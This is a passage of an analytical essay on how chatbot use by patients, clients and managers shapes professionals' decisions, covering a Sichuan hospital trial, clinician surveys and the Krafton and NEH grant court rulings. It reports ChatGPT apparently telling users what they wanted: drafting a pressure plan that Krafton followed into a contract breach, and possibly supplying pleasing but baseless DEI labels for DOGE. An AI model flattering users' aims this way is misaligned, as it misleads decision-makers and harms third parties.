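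The result for traditional Chinese medicine is a reason to be careful with these larger numbers. The chatbot mentioned such medicines in 11% of exchanges, and so in at most 14% of conversations, yet the estimated drop in prescriptions for them among users is 13 percentage points. Specific warnings could explain this drop only if nearly every conversation that mentioned traditional medicine prevented a prescription for it, but only 18% of visits normally end with one. The chatbot's many warnings about other medicines may have made patients wary of medicines in general. The true effect may also be smaller than 13 points, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 21 points.

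### Which physicians changed

After the experiment, the researchers asked the physicians whether medical knowledge that patients pick up elsewhere is helpful. Among those who called it "very helpful", offering patients the chatbot reduced prescribing by 10.4 points and increased testing by 9.4 points. Among the other physicians, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing rose by only 0.7, which could easily be chance.

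The survey also asked whether patients should closely follow physicians' recommendations. Prescribing fell by 3.2 points among physicians who strongly agreed and by 6.8 points among the rest. Chen and colleagues describe the effects as largely absent among physicians who emphasise authority, but 3.2 points is more than two-thirds of the average effect. Testing rose by 1.5 points among these physicians and by 4.6 points among the others, a difference that is not statistically significant.

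These comparisons rely on a survey that physicians answered after the experiment had ended. Some may have called patients' outside knowledge helpful because they had just spent a month seeing well-prepared patients. Prescribing records from January to May 2025 don't have this problem. Physicians who had prescribed more traditional medicine than the median in their department cut it by 2.8 points when patients had the link, compared with 0.5 points among the others. For antibiotics, the figures were 2.2 and 0.3 points.

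This is consistent with informed patients restraining physicians who prescribe too much, but heavy prescribers also have more prescriptions to cut. Profit does not obviously explain their heavy prescribing, because physicians' pay at this hospital does not depend on drug sales and the hospital is not allowed to mark up medicines. Patients may have been asking for medicines they didn't need, and the chatbot may have led some of them to stop asking.

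#### No spillover to other patients

Exposed physicians treated patients without the link the same way unexposed physicians treated theirs, and the gap between the two groups of physicians closed as soon as the experiment ended. So the physicians do not seem to have learned any general lesson from chatbot users, such as that they had been prescribing too many antibiotics.

The exposed physicians had little opportunity to develop new habits. Only 998 of their 11,666 visits followed a conversation with the chatbot, which is eight or nine patients per physician over the month. Physicians might well change their habits if half of their patients arrived with a chatbot's advice.

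The effect on patients may have lasted after the chatbot links stopped working. Between October and December 2025, patients from the treatment group were still 1.6 percentage points more likely than those from the control group to have a test at a visit. This result is borderline, and the difference in prescribing had disappeared. Some patients may have kept using other chatbots, or the first conversation may have convinced them that tests are worth asking for.

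### Accommodation or defensive testing

Chen and colleagues consider two explanations for the extra tests. Physicians may have agreed to patients' requests for them, or they may have ordered them to protect themselves because they felt that a better-informed, less deferential patient was more likely to start a dispute. The experiment can't directly separate the two. The researchers favour the first explanation because the increase came mainly from physicians who welcome patients' knowledge. If physicians were protecting themselves, one would expect more of the extra tests to come from those who dislike being questioned.

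Some independent evidence suggests that patients ask for tests. *Generative AI use before medical visits* reports a social-media survey in Poland in which 420 of 827 people who used AI for health questions said it had led to additional testing. The respondents may be unusually active patients, and they may misremember whether the idea came from the chatbot or the doctor. Still, a patient who has read that a blood test would help is likely to mention it.

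The argument for accommodation is reasonable but not very strong, because a physician who listens closely to patients may also notice sooner when one of them is likely to complain. The fall in prescribing could also reflect either accommodation or a wish to avoid complaints. Patients who have read about a drug's side effects may refuse it, but a physician may also avoid prescribing it because these patients would be the first to complain if something went wrong.

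A third possibility is that patients who had described their symptoms to a chatbot then described them better to the physician, who saw a reason for a test. In the physicians' survey, 24.8% of exposed physicians said their patients described symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of unexposed physicians. With 171 respondents, that gap amounts to about six people and could be due to chance.

Recordings of the consultations would show who first mentioned each test. The test results would also help, because tests that physicians order to please a patient or protect themselves should find a problem less often than tests they order on a real suspicion. If the extra tests found problems as often as the usual ones, better information would be the more likely explanation.

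### Satisfaction and compliance

In a survey after their visits, 84.5% of patients in the treatment group said they intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with about 90% in the other two groups. Adjusted for differences among patients and among physicians, the gap between the treatment and control groups is 4.1 points and statistically significant. Fewer patients in the treatment group were very satisfied with the visit (83.3%, compared with about 86%), but that difference could be due to chance.

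Only 13% of patients answered, and the rate was lower in the treatment group (11.0%) than in the control group (13.5%). If the chatbot affected who answered, respondents in the two groups could differ in compliance even if it changed no one's intentions. The hospital's records, which cover nearly all patients, show no clear difference between the groups in whether patients bought their prescribed medicines or completed their tests. But the records can't show whether patients took the medicines at home.

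The physicians, who answered at a much higher rate (95.5%), also reported less compliance. The share who called their patients very compliant was 5.7 percentage points lower among exposed physicians. Yet more of the exposed physicians found communication very smooth, while patients in the treatment group found it less smooth. The chatbot may have given patients more questions than a physician could answer in a nine-minute visit. Physicians would then see well-prepared patients, but the patients would leave with some questions unanswered.

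Clients who consult a chatbot can become less likely to follow professional advice without having been misled. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues in which patients with a medical professional in the family, who had a real expert to ask, also followed medical advice less. Some will have skipped treatment they didn't need and others will have missed treatment that would have helped, and the same is probably true of chatbot users.

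### Did care improve?

For every 1,000 visits by patients who received the link, about 46 fewer ended with a prescription and 27 more included a test. Whether patients benefited depends on which prescriptions were not written and what the tests found. They were probably better off if 40 of the 46 prescriptions were unnecessary and the rest mattered little, but if five would have treated a serious infection, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit of avoiding the others.

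The experiment did not check whether each decision was medically right. There is some reason for optimism, because the cuts in prescribing fell partly on antibiotics and traditional medicine, which Chinese physicians are widely thought to overprescribe. The drop in return visits is weaker evidence of improvement, because patients may not come back if they have recovered, have no prescription to renew, or have lost confidence and gone to another hospital.

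The Sichuan experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can influence professionals' decisions, but it doesn't show overreliance, because avoiding a useless antibiotic and missing a needed one both count as one fewer prescription. The physician also made the final decision in each case and could have insisted on their own judgment, so a physician who gives in to a bad request is partly responsible for the mistake.

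### How professionals react to clients who use AI

The open-minded physicians in Sichuan changed their decisions most, which suggests that a professional's attitude towards a client's AI use can affect what the client gets. Gerri Spassova of Monash University and Mauricio Palmeira of the University of South Florida studied this attitude in four experiments with roughly 180 to 300 people each. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) reports that participants were less motivated to work with a client who had also consulted AI than with one who had also consulted another human adviser. They also rated the AI users as less competent and less warm. They reacted this way even when the client had used AI only for background information.

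In one scenario described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined being a travel agent who had spent an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America. The client then booked through another agent, a human for half of the participants and an AI for the other half. A few months later, the client came back for help with a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time on the client if the other agent had been an AI. They had lost the sale either way, so the lost commission can't explain the difference. Spassova's explanation is that advisers consider AI much worse than themselves and feel insulted when a client treats the two as comparable.

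These results come from imagined situations, and only the first experiment used people with real experience as advisers. The others asked ordinary adults to imagine they were advisers. The experiments measured how willing people felt to work with the client, not whether they gave worse advice. A real adviser who feels slighted still has a reputation to protect and may have known the client for years.

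Spassova nevertheless thinks it is better for now if clients do not tell advisers that they consulted AI, especially when the relationship is new. This may avoid insulting the adviser, but if the chatbot's advice depends on a fact that the client got wrong or left out, the adviser can correct it only after hearing about the advice. A client could get most of the benefit by mentioning the chatbot's argument without its source, although the adviser would then not know which other errors to expect.

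#### Doctors report less hostility and more work

Doctors seem more relaxed about this than the advisers in those experiments. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports survey answers from 524 people who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor. Of these, 58.2% described the doctor's reaction as collaborative, 24.4% as neutral, 5.7% as dismissive and 2.7% as defensive.

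These figures leave out patients who kept quiet because they expected a bad reaction. More than one in five patients have hidden AI use from their doctor, according to *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, a survey of 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthcare providers commissioned by Zocdoc, which runs a website for booking medical appointments. Among the providers, 77% felt positive about patients using AI for health, but 83% had had to correct misinformation from it. Zocdoc benefits when patients feel comfortable enough to book a visit, so it has a reason to publicise the 77% figure. Both figures can be true, since a doctor may prefer a patient with a few wrong ideas to one with no interest in the problem.

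Even doctors who welcome these patients find that they take more work. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 262 of whom had seen a patient who used AI for health information in the previous six months. Of these, 79.4% said they spend more time with such patients and 65.7% said patients' AI use makes their decisions harder. More than half (55.3%) said they take the AI's information into account, and 75.6% said they discuss it with the patient. Physicians shared the questionnaire on social media, so the sample may not represent the profession. The survey also asked only whether visits take longer, not whether they are shorter, and people tend to agree with survey statements.

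In this survey, physicians under 30 gave patients' use of AI an average score of 17.8 out of 25, compared with 10.2 among those aged 50 and over. If younger physicians are also more willing to act on the AI advice patients bring, the effects in Sichuan could grow as older physicians retire. But younger physicians may become more sceptical with experience, and a single survey can't distinguish a difference between generations from a change that comes with experience.

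#### What psychiatrists see

Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, surveyed 408 psychiatrists and trainees in South Korea in late 2025 and analysed written answers from 311 of them. Some reported that patients check a psychiatrist's advice against a chatbot, ask for medicines it has recommended or compare its replies with the therapist's. Patients sometimes trusted the psychiatrist more when the chatbot agreed, but some lost trust or stopped following their treatment when it disagreed.

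A patient came to a psychiatrist angry that ChatGPT's diagnosis differed from their regular psychiatrist's, and said they could no longer trust that doctor. The psychiatrist who told the story concluded that the regular psychiatrist had been right, because the patient had told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they acknowledged. The same problem of missing facts affects business owners and accident victims, but it is harder to solve in psychiatry because the illness itself may make a person unaware of a symptom. Even if a chatbot asked about that symptom, the patient might answer incorrectly.

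Other psychiatrists described benefits. One patient regularly discussed concerns with a chatbot, then summarised the conversations at appointments and asked for the psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist considered this an efficient use of a short visit. Another patient had rarely told anyone their inner thoughts but became more able to express them in treatment after using a chatbot. One psychiatrist noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, and wondered whether the amount of conversation could help predict relapses.

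The survey asked for memorable experiences, so it probably collected more dramatic cases than ordinary ones. The stories also come only from psychiatrists, so when a patient and a psychiatrist disagreed about a diagnosis, a psychiatrist judged who was right. Kim and colleagues can therefore show what kinds of encounters happen, but not how common they are or how often the chatbot was correct.

#### When professionals refuse

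Some patients also complain that their doctor would not change a decision. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* analyses Reddit posts. In one, the poster wrote that several AI systems had repeatedly suggested the same diagnosis, but clinicians considered the disease too rare and would not test for it, even after repeated requests.

We can't tell whether these clinicians were stubborn or sensible without knowing the outcome. Agreement between several AI systems is weak evidence, since they may all miss the same fact. Suppose the disease affects 1 in 10,000 people with these symptoms, and a test detects every case but also gives a false positive in 1% of people without the disease. Testing 10,000 such patients would produce one true positive and about 100 false positives. The clinicians would have good reason to refuse the test unless something in the patient's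 history made the disease much more likely.

A lawyer can resist by declining to read a client's AI-generated material. In National Magazine's *When the robot does the research*, a Canadian lawyer describes receiving long AI-generated messages from a client as a kind of second opinion. The messages were confident and grammatical, but the lawyer thought explaining everything wrong with them would probably waste time, and had trouble finding a way to tell the client this.

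### Does it matter that the suggestion came from a chatbot?

Many of these effects might occur with any patient who seems informed. Chen and colleagues mention a 2011 experiment by Currie, Lin and Zhang in China, in which simulated patients visited physicians. Physicians prescribed fewer antibiotics to patients who showed some knowledge of the drugs, but also treated them less courteously. The Sichuan result was similar, with fewer antibiotics and somewhat less happy patients. Since the 2011 experiment came more than a decade before ChatGPT, the similarity suggests that physicians may be responding to the patient's knowledge or confidence more than to the chatbot.

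Isolating the effect of a chatbot as the source requires patients who make the same suggestion but attribute it to different sources. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026) registered such an experiment in online consultations, with a plan to randomly assign between 288 and 960 physicians to three groups. The patient's first message discloses a diagnosis from AI in one group, a diagnosis from a friend of a friend in another, and neither in the control group. A language model then plays the patient for the rest of the conversation, and the patient's profile is otherwise the same for every physician.

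The researchers know the true diagnosis and the best course of action in each case, so they can measure whether physicians' decisions get better or worse, which was not possible in the Sichuan experiment. They also planned to record how long physicians take to respond and what they write. If physicians do worse than in the control group whether or not the patient mentions AI when suggesting a diagnosis, any suggestion probably distracts them. If they do worse only when the patient mentions AI, resentment or misplaced trust in the technology would be a better explanation, and the written replies might show which. The trial was due to end in February 2026, but its results do not seem to be out yet.

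## When the person asking can overrule the expert

A doctor can decline to order a test that a patient requests on a chatbot's advice. But inside a company or a government agency, the expert often works for the person who consulted the chatbot, and that person makes the decision. The expert can object, but may then have to help carry out a plan they advised against.

Two US court rulings from 2026 describe such decisions in unusual detail, because the organisations had to hand over internal messages and their staff had to testify. One involves a video game company that wanted to avoid a payment, and the other officials who cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants.

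### Krafton and the earnout

Krafton, a South Korean game company, bought the California studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough by the end of 2025. Such a conditional payment is called an earnout. Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the Delaware judgment on the dispute that followed, gives the formula. Once the studio's revenue passed $69.8 million, Krafton owed $3.12 for each further dollar:

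earnout = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million

The contract also protected the people who were supposed to earn this money. The founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's president, Ted Gill, kept operational control, including over when to launch a game, as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

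In May 2025, the studio was planning an August early access release of Subnautica 2, the sequel to its most successful game. Early access means selling an unfinished game and improving it with players' feedback. Krafton's finance team forecast that the release would produce an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. The base case implies revenue of about $131 million (191.8/3.12 + 69.8 ≈ 131.3). Krafton estimated the studio's enterprise value at only about $93.5 million, less than half of the base-case payment.

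Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the acquisition and thought the company had overpaid. He worried that paying the earnout as well would make him look like a "pushover".

#### The warnings and ChatGPT's first answer

By the end of May, Kim was discussing the earnout with Krafton's legal department and with Maria Park, its head of corporate development. Park told him she didn't think the game was in such bad shape, which could make its readiness debatable in a lawsuit. On June 2 she warned that firing the three leaders, even for cause, would probably not cancel the earnout if the studio met its sales goal, and could lead to a lawsuit and harm Krafton's reputation.

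The contract supports Park's warning. It reduced the revenue that counted towards the earnout by $1 million for each of the three who left. Even if this rule covered people Krafton had dismissed, losing all three would have lowered the payment by only $9.36 million (3 × $3.12 million), or about 5% of the base case.

Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He passed this on to Park and complained that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around". ChatGPT's answer matched the expert's on the question Kim most wanted answered, and nothing since suggests it was wrong.

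Accounts differ on how far Kim had turned away from his professionals. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, writes that Kim bypassed his legal team, but Will writes that Kim had already involved the legal department and asked Park to contact it after ChatGPT's discouraging answer. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, attribute the warning about dismissals to the legal team, while Will attributes it to Park. Either way, Kim had heard professional advice before he received the chatbot's plan.

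#### The plan and what Krafton did with it

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the two sides could not agree. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, the head of strategy. The table compares three of the document's recommendations with what Krafton did.

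| ChatGPT's recommendation | Krafton's action |
| --- | --- |
| Keep saying that quality and fans' trust come first, so the dispute doesn't look like a big company against a small studio | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites without the studio's involvement, falsely saying that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Secure the rights to publish the game and access to its code | Locked the studio out of publishing on Steam, the largest PC shop for its games, and ignored Gill's requests to return control |
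| Prepare memos on the contract, log all communications and seek outside advice | Sent a legal letter demanding that the founders return to their old jobs, and gathered material on Cleveland's film projects |

The plan also proposed retention packages for key staff and a mix of hard and soft pressure on the studio. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month.

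Without access to Steam, Gill had to negotiate. When the talks stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on June 27 that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1, Krafton dismissed all three leaders. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. Krafton replaced Gill with a part-time chief executive who had never played any of the studio's games or overseen an early access release.

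The takeover gave Krafton the power to block the game's release, which a dismissal alone would not have done. The studio's new board, which Krafton controlled, resolved that nobody could release the game without its approval. If the game wasn't on sale before the earnout period ended, it would add nothing to the revenue that counted toward the earnout, however well it sold later.

#### Krafton's defence and the ruling

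The former shareholders sued on July 10. Krafton first defended the dismissals by saying that the game was not ready. It later dropped this argument and said instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of confidential data.

Both arguments had some basis in fact. Cleveland was spending about four hours a week on a Subnautica film, and McGuire alone had downloaded 99,902 files. But Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. The downloads were wrong, but the leaders had downloaded the files to protect the studio's work during the takeover, and had returned them. Neither amounted to the intentional dishonesty that the contract required.

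On March 16, 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract both by dismissing the three and by taking control of the studio. The judgment put Gill back in charge and let him decide when to release the game, but it did not reinstate the founders. It also moved the end of the basic earnout period from December 31, 2025 to mid-September 2026, an extension of 258 days to match the length of Gill's absence. When Dhanawade and colleagues described the ruling, the court had yet to hold a second phase of the case, which would decide whether Krafton had reduced the earnout and what damages it might owe. Krafton did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Gioino.

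### Did Kim defer to the chatbot?

If Kim had deferred to ChatGPT's first answer, he would probably have prepared to pay. Instead he stopped asking whether Krafton could cancel the earnout and asked how it could put pressure on the studio. The second answer did not contradict the first, since a payment can be hard to cancel even if there are ways to bully the people owed it. Nothing in Will's account suggests that ChatGPT told Kim the takeover would be lawful.

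The evidence therefore makes it more likely that Kim kept asking until the answers served his aim than that he trusted a machine over his staff. But there is a large gap in the evidence, because Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one about cancelling the earnout. We don't know how he worded his questions, how many times he tried, or whether ChatGPT added warnings that he ignored. Because language models tend to be sycophantic, he may have needed only one loaded question to get the plan.

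It's also hard to tell how much the plan changed what Krafton did. Kim had been exploring dismissals before he asked ChatGPT about the earnout. On June 4, Yoon circulated next steps that already included a draft announcement to fans, so some of the ideas may have come from staff. But Will credits ChatGPT with the idea of the task force, and the lockdown of Steam closely matches its advice. ChatGPT probably influenced how Krafton acted, but the wish to avoid paying came from Kim.

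A human adviser could have written a similar plan, but a lawyer would have had to consider whether the contract allowed Krafton to take control of publishing, and might have refused to continue without an answer. Park had already told Kim what could go wrong. With ChatGPT, Kim could get a detailed plan without having to persuade anyone who had read the contract and disagreed with him.

Kim may also have understood the legal risk and accepted it. Suppose he thought a takeover had a 25% chance of avoiding the whole base-case payment. That chance would be worth 0.25 × $191.8 million = $48 million, which might have seemed enough to risk a lawsuit. In that case, more accurate legal advice would not have stopped him, because he already thought the takeover was risky. Will's findings show that the takeover broke the contract, but not what odds Kim had in mind.

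### The humanities grants

In the second case, officials asked a chatbot a question that staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities had already answered. The endowment is a US government agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Applications go through peer review, then receive recommendations from staff and from a council of private citizens chosen for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them. The agency's chair makes the final decision. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, cites testimony that chairs have followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time.

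The agency had rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cases, in which grantees had not complied with the terms.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. The endowment's staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated how closely each was connected to these subjects, as low, medium, high or not applicable. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, testified that the review was meant to identify grants that might be terminated. The staff were therefore not rating the grants to defend the agency's past choices, and they still cleared many of them.

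#### One question for every grant

On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the endowment's leaders. They worked for DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had created that year to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

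The endowment sent them the staff's ratings the next day. Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that the staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and include an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or what the agency's reviewers had written about them.

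This procedure could only add grants to the cancellation list. Fox used ChatGPT to check projects that the staff had cleared, so its answers could not remove a project that the staff had rated high. He did not run a similar check for grants that the staff had wrongly flagged. The words "at all" also meant that even a slight connection counted, and most research about people touches on some group's identity or history.

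The results included a project to recover ancient Jewish writings attributed to Moses, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a book about American women in Paris. ChatGPT also gave the DEI label to a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. Its explanation was only a summary of the project followed by "#DEI".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox and Cavanaugh wanted and supplied reasons to please them. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it for the ruling. Different errors may also have different causes. ChatGPT flagged a plan to digitise African American newspapers because it would preserve underrepresented voices, which is reasonable if the question is whether the project relates to DEI "at all". The plastics answer isn't reasonable under any ordinary definition. Rerunning the same descriptions with a neutral question,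 and then with a definition of DEI, would show how much of the problem came from the wording.

#### The acting chair's objections

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in lists that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a "DEI Rationale". McDonald received these lists, but no one told him that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

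On April 1, McDonald wrote to Fox that if the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it. But he added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

They had also been pressing McDonald to move faster. The day before, Fox had told him that they were getting "pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on their side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to save time.

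McDonald agreed under oath that several of the rationales lawyers showed him did not identify anything related to DEI. In one, ChatGPT had linked a project digitising books with movable paper flaps to "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant.

Fox carried out most of the terminations on April 2. The notices went out under McDonald's name, but DOGE officials had typed his signature and sent them from accounts outside the agency. According to one version, the endowment was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. That version mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a grantee who received it could not have challenged ChatGPT's rationale. Some grantees had made plans that depended on the money. The philosopher Katalin Balog said that her grant had required her to take leave from her teaching job.

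#### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's orders and reduced spending, and that McDonald had made the final decision. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government also argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument".

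On May 7, 2026, the court ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to carry them out. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, says the order requires the government to withdraw the termination notices but not to pay the money immediately, which may take a separate lawsuit. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), another plaintiff, told grantees that the government appealed on July 6 but still had to comply in the meantime. The case is before the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

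### Constitutional limits and missing expertise

None of the ruling's three holdings depends on a finding that non-experts shouldn't use ChatGPT to judge scholarship. The government may not cancel grants because it dislikes the ideas in them, so the free speech problem would remain even if a panel of historians had read every application and correctly identified the disfavoured views. DOGE also had no legal power over these grants, and hiring better-qualified staff would not have given it any.

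The equal protection claim is more closely related to how the grants were selected. The Constitutional Accountability Center points out that Fox's searches included words such as "Black", "Indigenous" and "gay" but not "white" or "heterosexual", and that ChatGPT classified some grants as DEI because they concerned particular races, religions or genders. But experts could also have applied those criteria, and while their knowledge would have made the selection more accurate, it would not have made it lawful.

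Conversely, the decision could be unconstitutional even if the classifications were accurate. The evidence about accuracy comes from the staff's ratings, McDonald's testimony and the examples in the ruling. It shows that ChatGPT made some absurd mistakes and that people who knew the agency's work would have caught at least some of them. The plaintiffs and the judge had good reason to pick striking examples, so this evidence can't be used to calculate an error rate. To estimate one, researchers could agree on a definition of DEI, then have independent scholars read the full applications for a random sample of the grants and rate them against it.

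To give a useful second opinion, the reviewers would have had to look at more than a short summary. A defender of DOGE could say that outsiders were needed because the agency's staff would protect grants they had helped to award, and that is a fair reason to want a second opinion. Collins also quotes McMahon as accepting that a new administration may pursue lawful funding priorities.

Lack of time partly explains why they didn't. On March 12, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, and the terminations began less than three weeks later. Spending half an hour on each application would have taken about 650 hours, or eight full working weeks for two people. ChatGPT could attach a reason to every grant in less than three weeks, but somebody still had to read the applications to know whether the reasons were any good.

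### Cause or justification

At the endowment, the chatbot's output seems to have been more a justification for the decision than its cause. Cavanaugh's March 12 list was titled "Biden Grants" and already said that the remaining $322 million could presumably be "clawed back". McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". Wolfson said that Fox and Cavanaugh made it clear they wanted to cancel grants that did not fit the administration's priorities, not only those related to DEI.

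The final numbers support this. About 1,477 grants ended up on the lists for cancellation, while only about 40 from the Biden years survived:

1,477 / (1,477 + 40) = 97%

When a procedure cancels 97% of grants, classifying them makes little difference to the outcome. McDonald's email also suggests that some projects stayed on the list even though, according to their own rationale, they had no DEI component. If Fox and Cavanaugh had trusted ChatGPT's judgement, they would have spared those projects.

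ChatGPT may still have mattered for some grants. The staff's ratings gave DOGE no reason to cancel projects marked "not applicable", but ChatGPT's rationales did. Without them, McDonald might have objected more strongly, or DOGE might have had to explain the cancellations solely by the new administration's priorities. We can't know whether that would have saved any grants. McDonald gave way even after noticing that some of the rationales were poor.

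Krafton used ChatGPT earlier in the process than the endowment did, to work out what to do. The company's later actions reflect ChatGPT's advice, so the chatbot is more likely to have influenced what happened there. In both organisations, though, the people in charge knew what result they wanted before they got the answer they used.

The idea of overreliance doesn't fit these cases well. Kim rejected ChatGPT's answer about the earnout when it was probably right, which is underreliance. Despite Park's warning, he then followed a plan that led Krafton to break its contract, which looks like overreliance if he wanted to protect Krafton from a lawsuit. Fox preferred ChatGPT's answers to the ratings of staff who knew the grants better. But he testified that he wanted to "isolate" more grants to terminate, so a weak reason to cancel a grant was more useful to him than an accurate finding that it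 had nothing to do with DEI.

Better answers would probably help a person who sincerely wants to know whether a grant relates to DEI or a contract allows a dismissal. They would help someone looking for support much less, because that person can reword the question or ignore the reply. Kim, for example, got an accurate answer about the earnout and then asked about something else.

### Who could object

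Of the two experts who objected, only Park knew that ChatGPT was involved, because Kim told her its answer. She could compare that answer with her own advice, and she sent him the clause that gave the studio's leaders control. Professionals may resent a client who mentions a chatbot, but hiding its use from McDonald prevented him from making the most obvious objection, which was that ChatGPT had been given only a short description of each project and no definition of DEI.

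Knowing more would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Park understood the risk but had no authority over the earnout and could not stop Kim. McDonald had legal authority over the grants but treated the decision as DOGE's. His case shows that formal power to overrule a non-expert is of little use to an expert who doesn't feel able to use it.

Effective opposition came from people outside the chain of command. Krafton could fire Gill, but the studio's former shareholders could still enforce the contract. Grantees and scholarly associations went to court, so DOGE could not ignore them as it could McDonald. These people succeeded because they had legal rights, which did not depend on knowing more than Kim or Fox.

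The courts also found that neither Krafton nor DOGE had the authority to overrule the people it did. Krafton controlled the Steam account in practice, and DOGE officials could send termination notices, but the contract gave the launch decision to the studio's leaders and the law gave DOGE no say over the grants. A chief executive can normally reject a specialist's recommendation, and sometimes should, since the specialist may know the law but not be responsible for the budget. A manager therefore needs to ask both whether a chatbot's plan would work and whether the decision is theirs to make before following it.

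Lawsuits were a slow way to settle this. Gill was out of his job for more than eight months. The trial court temporarily blocked the terminations in 2025, but the grantees waited about 13 months for its final ruling. A professional's objection at the start is much faster, if the person in charge listens.

### Why these cases may be unusual

Two lawsuits can't show how often managers overrule their experts after consulting a chatbot, because courts mostly see decisions that hurt somebody enough to sue. If 1,000 chief executives asked a chatbot how to escape a contract and 990 gave up when it said they couldn't, no judge would hear about the 990. In some of those cases, the chatbot would have prevented a bad decision by giving the same answer as the executive's lawyers.

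Many harmful decisions will also stay hidden. The government first gave the court only 27 documents about the grant terminations, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. ChatGPT's role entered the record only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Kim had deleted some of his conversations, so the court learned much of what it knew about them from his messages to colleagues. If a dispute settles early, outsiders may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

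Anonymous stories about bosses who quote ChatGPT at their specialists don't fill this gap. The person telling the story is usually the specialist the boss overruled, and readers can't see the boss's question, the chatbot's full answer or what happened afterwards. The stories can suggest what to study, but they can't show that the specialist was right or that the chatbot changed the boss's decision.

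An experiment could test whether managers defer to a chatbot or use it to find support for what they already want. Researchers could give managers a business problem and a specialist's correct but unwelcome advice, then let them question a chatbot as often as they liked. Half the managers would earn a bonus for making the right decision, and the other half for reaching a particular outcome. If both groups accepted the chatbot's first wrong answer equally often, misplaced trust would be the better explanation. If the second group kept rewording the question after correct answers and stopped when they got a convenient one, they would be looking for support, as Kim appears to have done.

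## When clients act against their professional's advice

Clients can dismiss a lawyer who refuses to file a hopeless motion and file it themselves. Patients can't make a doctor write a prescription, but they can stop taking a medicine without telling anyone. They are usually within their rights, since it is their lawsuit or their body. A specialist overruled by a manager often stays in the organisation and can object again, but a dismissed lawyer can't correct the client's next mistake.

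The best-documented example is Graciela Dela Torre, whose court filings led the insurer Nippon Life to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. She is not a party to that lawsuit, but most public information about her conversations with ChatGPT comes from it. Court records confirm the dates and rulings, but Nippon Life, her opponent in two other cases, has not proved its account of what she asked ChatGPT and why she acted as she did.

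### The settlement and the email

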